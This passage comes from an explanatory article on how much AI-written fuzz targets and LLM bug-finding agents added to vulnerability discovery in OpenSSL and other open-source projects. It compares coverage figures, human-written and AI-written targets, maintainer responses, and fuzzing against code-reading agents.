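Once a target did that, the bad input was easy to generate. Of the 256 polynomials that fit in one byte, 63 have no constant term and would still have passed the old check on the number of terms. The fuzzer would also need a value large enough to require reduction, but such values are not rare. A person who had thought of fuzzing this function could have written a suitable target, so Google's claim holds for the targets that existed but is little evidence of what people could have written.

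People had also come close to finding the bug by other means. Dukhovni's note on the fix mentions an earlier report of "a closely related issue". The developer dongbeiouba's copy of the note, *Harden BN_GF2m_poly2arr against misuse* (2025), identifies that report as issue 19826 in OpenSSL's public tracker. The note doesn't specify whether the report concerned the missing constant term, the miscount or the excessive degree, so we can't tell from it whether anyone found CVE-2024-9143 before Google did.

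In November 2022, an OpenBSD developer fixed an off-by-one error in that project's version of `BN_GF2m_poly2arr`. This sounds like the miscount that let 0xf3 through, although no link to issue 19826 appears in OpenBSD's log or Dukhovni's note. If it was the same error, it stayed in OpenSSL for almost two more years, until the report from OSS-Fuzz-Gen led Dukhovni to rework the function.

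## How much did AI-written targets add to what fuzzing already found?

AI-written targets added very little to the number of vulnerabilities found. When Google announced the 26 new ones, OSS-Fuzz had helped developers fix more than 11,000 in eight years. The 26 came from about a year and a half of work. At its average rate, OSS-Fuzz would have found about 2,000 in that time, so the new targets added a little over 1%.

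The 26 bugs were in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours, and the existing targets had missed them. They were unusual for OSS-Fuzz, which catches many mistakes soon after a developer makes them, as it did with FreeType in 2016.

### What kinds of bugs were they?

The later list of 30 bugs, in the copy on Ecosyste.ms, breaks down as follows:

| Type of bug | Number |
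|---|---:|
| Out-of-bounds read | 19 |
| Out-of-bounds write, or both read and write | 4 |
| Use of memory after the program freed it | 2 |
| Use of memory before the program gave it a value | 2 |
| Access before the start of a block on the stack | 1 |
| Running an attacker's code in a Java program | 1 |
| Extremely slow text matching | 1 |

An out-of-bounds read usually causes a crash at worst, but it can leak secrets, as Heartbleed did. The Java bug could be the most serious, but the maintainers had not yet confirmed either that bug or the slow text matching.

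Only the OpenSSL entry lists a CVE, so most of the 30 bugs have no public severity rating, and seven entries don't name the project. The bugs without a CVE may still be harmful, since many projects fix memory errors without requesting one. The "26 vulnerabilities" are therefore best read as faults that could matter for security, though not all of them are known to be exploitable.

### How much more code did the fuzzer reach?

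In a January 2024 experiment on 297 projects, the system produced at least one target that increased coverage for 160 of them. The other 137 gained no coverage, and for some of these the LLM couldn't write any working target. By November, AI-written targets had increased coverage in 272 projects, adding more than 370,000 newly covered lines in total, or about 1,400 per project. Google didn't publish an updated count of projects without a working target.

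Google's most striking figure was a 7,000% increase in the lines covered in one project, from 77 to 5,434. The table on Ecosyste.ms lists the project as oneDNN, a library for neural networks. It also lists the project's total size as 210 lines, far fewer than the new targets covered.

The mismatch arises because, according to the notes below the table, the "total" includes only the code that the old, human-written targets had compiled, and new targets may bring in more of the project. The old oneDNN targets had compiled 210 lines and run 77 of them. The new ones compiled much more of the library and reached thousands of new lines, but the percentage is so large mainly because the old targets had barely tested the library.

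Other rows also give reason to doubt the percentages. The new targets reached 34,493 lines of mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, which is over six times the gain in oneDNN. The table gives mruby's relative gain as 0%, apparently because the old targets had covered no lines and the gain can't be divided by zero. For usbguard, a tool that blocks untrusted USB devices, the table lists 20,979 lines as already covered, which is more than the total of 3,564 lines it gives.

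The video library openh264 is a more useful example. Its old targets covered 11,470 of 19,123 lines, and the new ones added 5,751. If the total number of lines stayed the same, coverage rose from 60% to 90%, a large improvement for a project that people had already tested fairly well.

### Why covered code can still contain bugs

In cJSON, a library for reading JSON data, an LLM-written target found a new vulnerability in a function that a human-written target already tested. Google explained that the same code can behave differently under different settings, and line coverage doesn't record which combinations a fuzzer has tried.

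An invented function shows how this can happen:

```c
char third_letter(const char *text, int strict) {
    if (strict && strlen(text) < 3)
        return '?';
    return text[2];
}
```

C counts from 0, so `text[2]` is the third character. Suppose a target always sets `strict` to 1. The function then returns a question mark for short texts and the third character for longer ones, so the fuzzer soon runs every line without an error. A second target that sets `strict` to 0 covers fewer lines, but it makes the function read past the end of any one-letter text.

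This is a reason to write several different targets for the same function, which an LLM can do easily. It also makes the 370,000 newly covered lines only a rough measure of what the system added. That figure leaves out what a target like the one for cJSON adds if it runs already covered lines in a new way, and it includes many lines that have no bugs.

### Did the LLM discover the OpenSSL bug?

The LLM only wrote the fuzz target that led to CVE-2024-9143. A conventional fuzzer and a sanitizer caught the bug, and people reviewed the crash. Google nevertheless described the bug as one of the first vulnerabilities in critical software "discovered by LLMs".

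There is a good case for crediting the LLM anyway, because the fuzzer and the sanitizer had been available for years but found this bug only with the new target. When a person writes a target and a fuzzer then finds a bug, people usually credit the person. The finder of CVE-2015-1788 also relied on a fuzzer to generate the input.

On the other hand, saying that the LLM "discovered" the bug suggests that it noticed something wrong with the code. Writing the target required knowing how to call OpenSSL's functions, but not that a polynomial without a constant term would break them. The fuzzer would have found the same bug if a much simpler program had produced the same target.

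*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits OSS-Fuzz-Gen as a whole with finding the OpenSSL bug. One phrase in Google's announcement, "found with AI", is more accurate because it allows that the fuzzer played a part.

The word "discovered" fits another bug in the announcement better, because an LLM itself identified the faulty code. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an LLM agent that looks for bugs by reading code, found an exploitable memory error in SQLite. Google's researchers then tried to find it with traditional fuzzing and failed, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*.

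### Would new human-written targets have done as well?

Google compared its new targets with the ones projects already had. It reported no trial in which people wrote new targets for the same functions with the same time or money, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from using an LLM and how much from having any new target. Google also reported no comparison with older tools, such as FuzzGen and FUDGE, that could generate targets without an LLM.

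The closest thing to such a trial is a test of QuartetFuzz, a target-writing system from Texas A&M University and the security company AISLE. One LLM agent chooses which functions to test, a second studies how to call them, and a third writes the target. The third agent then tests the target with inputs designed to expose its mistakes, so that it can fix them before they cause false crashes in the main fuzzing run.

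Sheng and colleagues chose 100 human-written targets from 39 OSS-Fuzz projects and had three systems, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, write targets for the same functions. Each target ran ten times for ten minutes, starting with no sample inputs. The table below shows branch coverage, which is the share of the program's branches that the fuzzer reached. An `if`, for example, has one branch for true and one for false.

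| Source of targets | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Working targets | Cost per target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 17.7% | 17.6% | 100 | – |
| QuartetFuzz | 17.7% | 17.5% | 96 | $1.65 |
| PromeFuzz | 12.5% | 13.4% | 74 | $1.98 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 10.8% | 9.2% | 64 | $2.43 |

QuartetFuzz matched the human-written targets and beat OSS-Fuzz-Gen by 6.9 percentage points in line coverage and 8.3 in branch coverage. Most of the gap in line coverage comes from targets that didn't work, which counted as zero. Among working targets, average line coverage was about 18.4% for QuartetFuzz and 16.9% for OSS-Fuzz-Gen, although the two sets cover different functions. Even with a 2026 LLM, then, the main weakness of Google's system was that some of its targets didn't work, as Google had reported in 2024. QuartetFuzz's developers ran the comparison and modified OSS-Fuzz-Gen to accept the same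 instructions as the other systems.

The individual results also show why a mix of targets helps. For one WebAssembly tool, QuartetFuzz's target let the fuzzer switch every optional feature on or off, while the human-written target kept the default settings. Line coverage rose by 8 points. For part of HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text on a screen, the human-written target called more than ten functions in varying combinations. QuartetFuzz's target tested only one simple sequence, and its coverage was 4.2 points lower.

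Matching people in this test is impressive, but it doesn't show how much AI-written targets add to existing fuzzing. The researchers measured coverage, not bugs, and they had excluded any human-written target that crashed within ten minutes. In normal use, OSS-Fuzz runs a target for years and builds up a large collection of inputs, so targets that are equal after ten minutes may not stay equal. The researchers hid the human-written targets from the agent during the test, but those targets are public, so the LLM could have seen them in training, as with the punycode bug in 2023.

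The researchers also used QuartetFuzz to look for new bugs in 23 projects, most of which OSS-Fuzz already tested. They spent about $800 on LLM use and submitted 42 reports. Maintainers fixed or confirmed 29, rejected two and had yet to review the other 11. This is good evidence that AI-written targets can still find bugs that years of fuzzing have missed, though the researchers did not test what people could find with the same budget.

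### Repairing human-written targets

Some human-written targets were faulty, which made them easy to improve on. Sheng and colleagues used QuartetFuzz to check 586 human-written targets in 70 OSS-Fuzz projects and found faults in 53. Maintainers confirmed 45 of these faults and had fixed 35 by the time of the paper. One HarfBuzz target tested the memory address of the fuzzer's input instead of the input itself. Correcting one character increased the target's line coverage 29-fold.

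Another faulty target belonged to OpenSSL and called the library's encryption functions in the wrong order. After QuartetFuzz corrected the order, the fuzzer triggered an out-of-bounds read in OpenSSL's code for DES, an old encryption standard. The bug was more than 25 years old, and OpenSSL has since fixed it. A person wrote the target, an LLM repaired it and a fuzzer found the bug, so naming a single discoverer is even harder.

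The audit cost about $720, or a little over a dollar per target. Maintainers can also accept repairs more easily than new targets, because they already have the original target and can see that the repaired version reaches more code.

### Will maintainers accept the help?

A new target adds little if the project's maintainers ignore its crashes. Sheng and colleagues contacted the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working together on AI-generated targets and bug reports, and 58% never replied. Another 24% were receptive and 10% refused outright. Both figures appear to be shares of all 50 projects.

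Maintainers worried most about false reports. Earlier automated tools had sent them many crashes that came with convincing sanitizer reports but were caused by mistakes in the fuzz target. The silence of maintainers who didn't reply is harder to interpret, since many volunteers don't answer unexpected messages. Some projects did adopt the results. OpenSSL, for example, accepted QuartetFuzz's rewritten target for its QUIC server (QUIC is a newer protocol for internet connections). The new target covers 2.64 times as many branches as the old one.

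### Fuzzing compared with reading code

By 2026, LLM agents could also find many bugs without a fuzzer. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. Both look for bugs in new code in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli runs continuously, while Big Sleep reviews new changes once a day and writes a test program for each bug it finds.

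The results for April to September 2026 depend heavily on what counts:

| What counts | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---:|---:|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Many of Big Sleep's early reports were about faulty settings with little effect on security, and many of Fuzzilli's were duplicates that the reporting system had failed to recognise. The most useful of the three measures is the number of actionable vulnerabilities, meaning those that led to at least one fix and were neither duplicates nor intended behaviour. Groß called the result on that measure roughly a tie.

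The overlap between the two systems was 25% in the bug reports. Groß considers this too low, probably because developers often fix a bug that one system reports before the other can find it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60%. Even at the higher figure, about two in five vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the systems, so Groß recommends using both.

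The comparison shows that a good fuzzer was still finding vulnerabilities in late 2026 that a strong code-reading agent missed. It covers one program, and the fuzzer, Fuzzilli, was built specially for programs of that kind. It also leaves out cost, because Google had not tuned either system to find bugs cheaply. Fuzzilli doesn't depend on LLM-written targets, so the comparison doesn't measure their value.

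### Later AI-found bugs in OpenSSL

Since 2024, AI systems have found many more vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, most of them credited to AISLE. The company found three in August 2025. In January 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve more on a single day, and AISLE attributed all of them to its "autonomous analyzer". *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes AISLE as saying it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers.

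OpenSSL's official credits support the January claim. *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE researchers with finding all twelve vulnerabilities, one of them jointly with a researcher from another company. It credits only people, so the evidence that an AI system found them comes from AISLE.

| OpenSSL bugs | What the AI did | Did a fuzzer find them? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-9143 | Wrote the fuzz target | Yes |
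| DES bug (2026) | Repaired a human-written target | Yes |
| Three bugs, August 2025 | Found them, according to AISLE | Unclear |
| Twelve bugs, January 2026 | Found them, according to AISLE | Unclear, but probably not all |

"Autonomous analyzer" could mean that AISLE's system reads code, runs a fuzzer, or does both. One bug it found made OpenSSL's command-line tool sign only the first 16 megabytes of a larger file and report success. In another, an encryption function could leave the last 1 to 15 bytes of a message unencrypted. Neither bug misuses memory, so an ordinary sanitizer would not have detected them. To find them, the system must have read the code or checked whether the output was correct.

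Others could have been found by either method. The most serious of the twelve, CVE-2025-15467, is a buffer overflow in the code that reads encrypted messages. OpenSSL rated it "High" because an attacker without a valid key could trigger it with a crafted message and might be able to run code. A fuzzer with the right target could in principle have found it.

Of the other eleven, OpenSSL rated one "Moderate" and ten "Low", the same rating it gave CVE-2024-9143. On 1 December 2026, OpenSSL fixed another 16 bugs, three of them moderate and the rest low, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). That report doesn't name the finders, so it's unclear whether AI found any of these 16.
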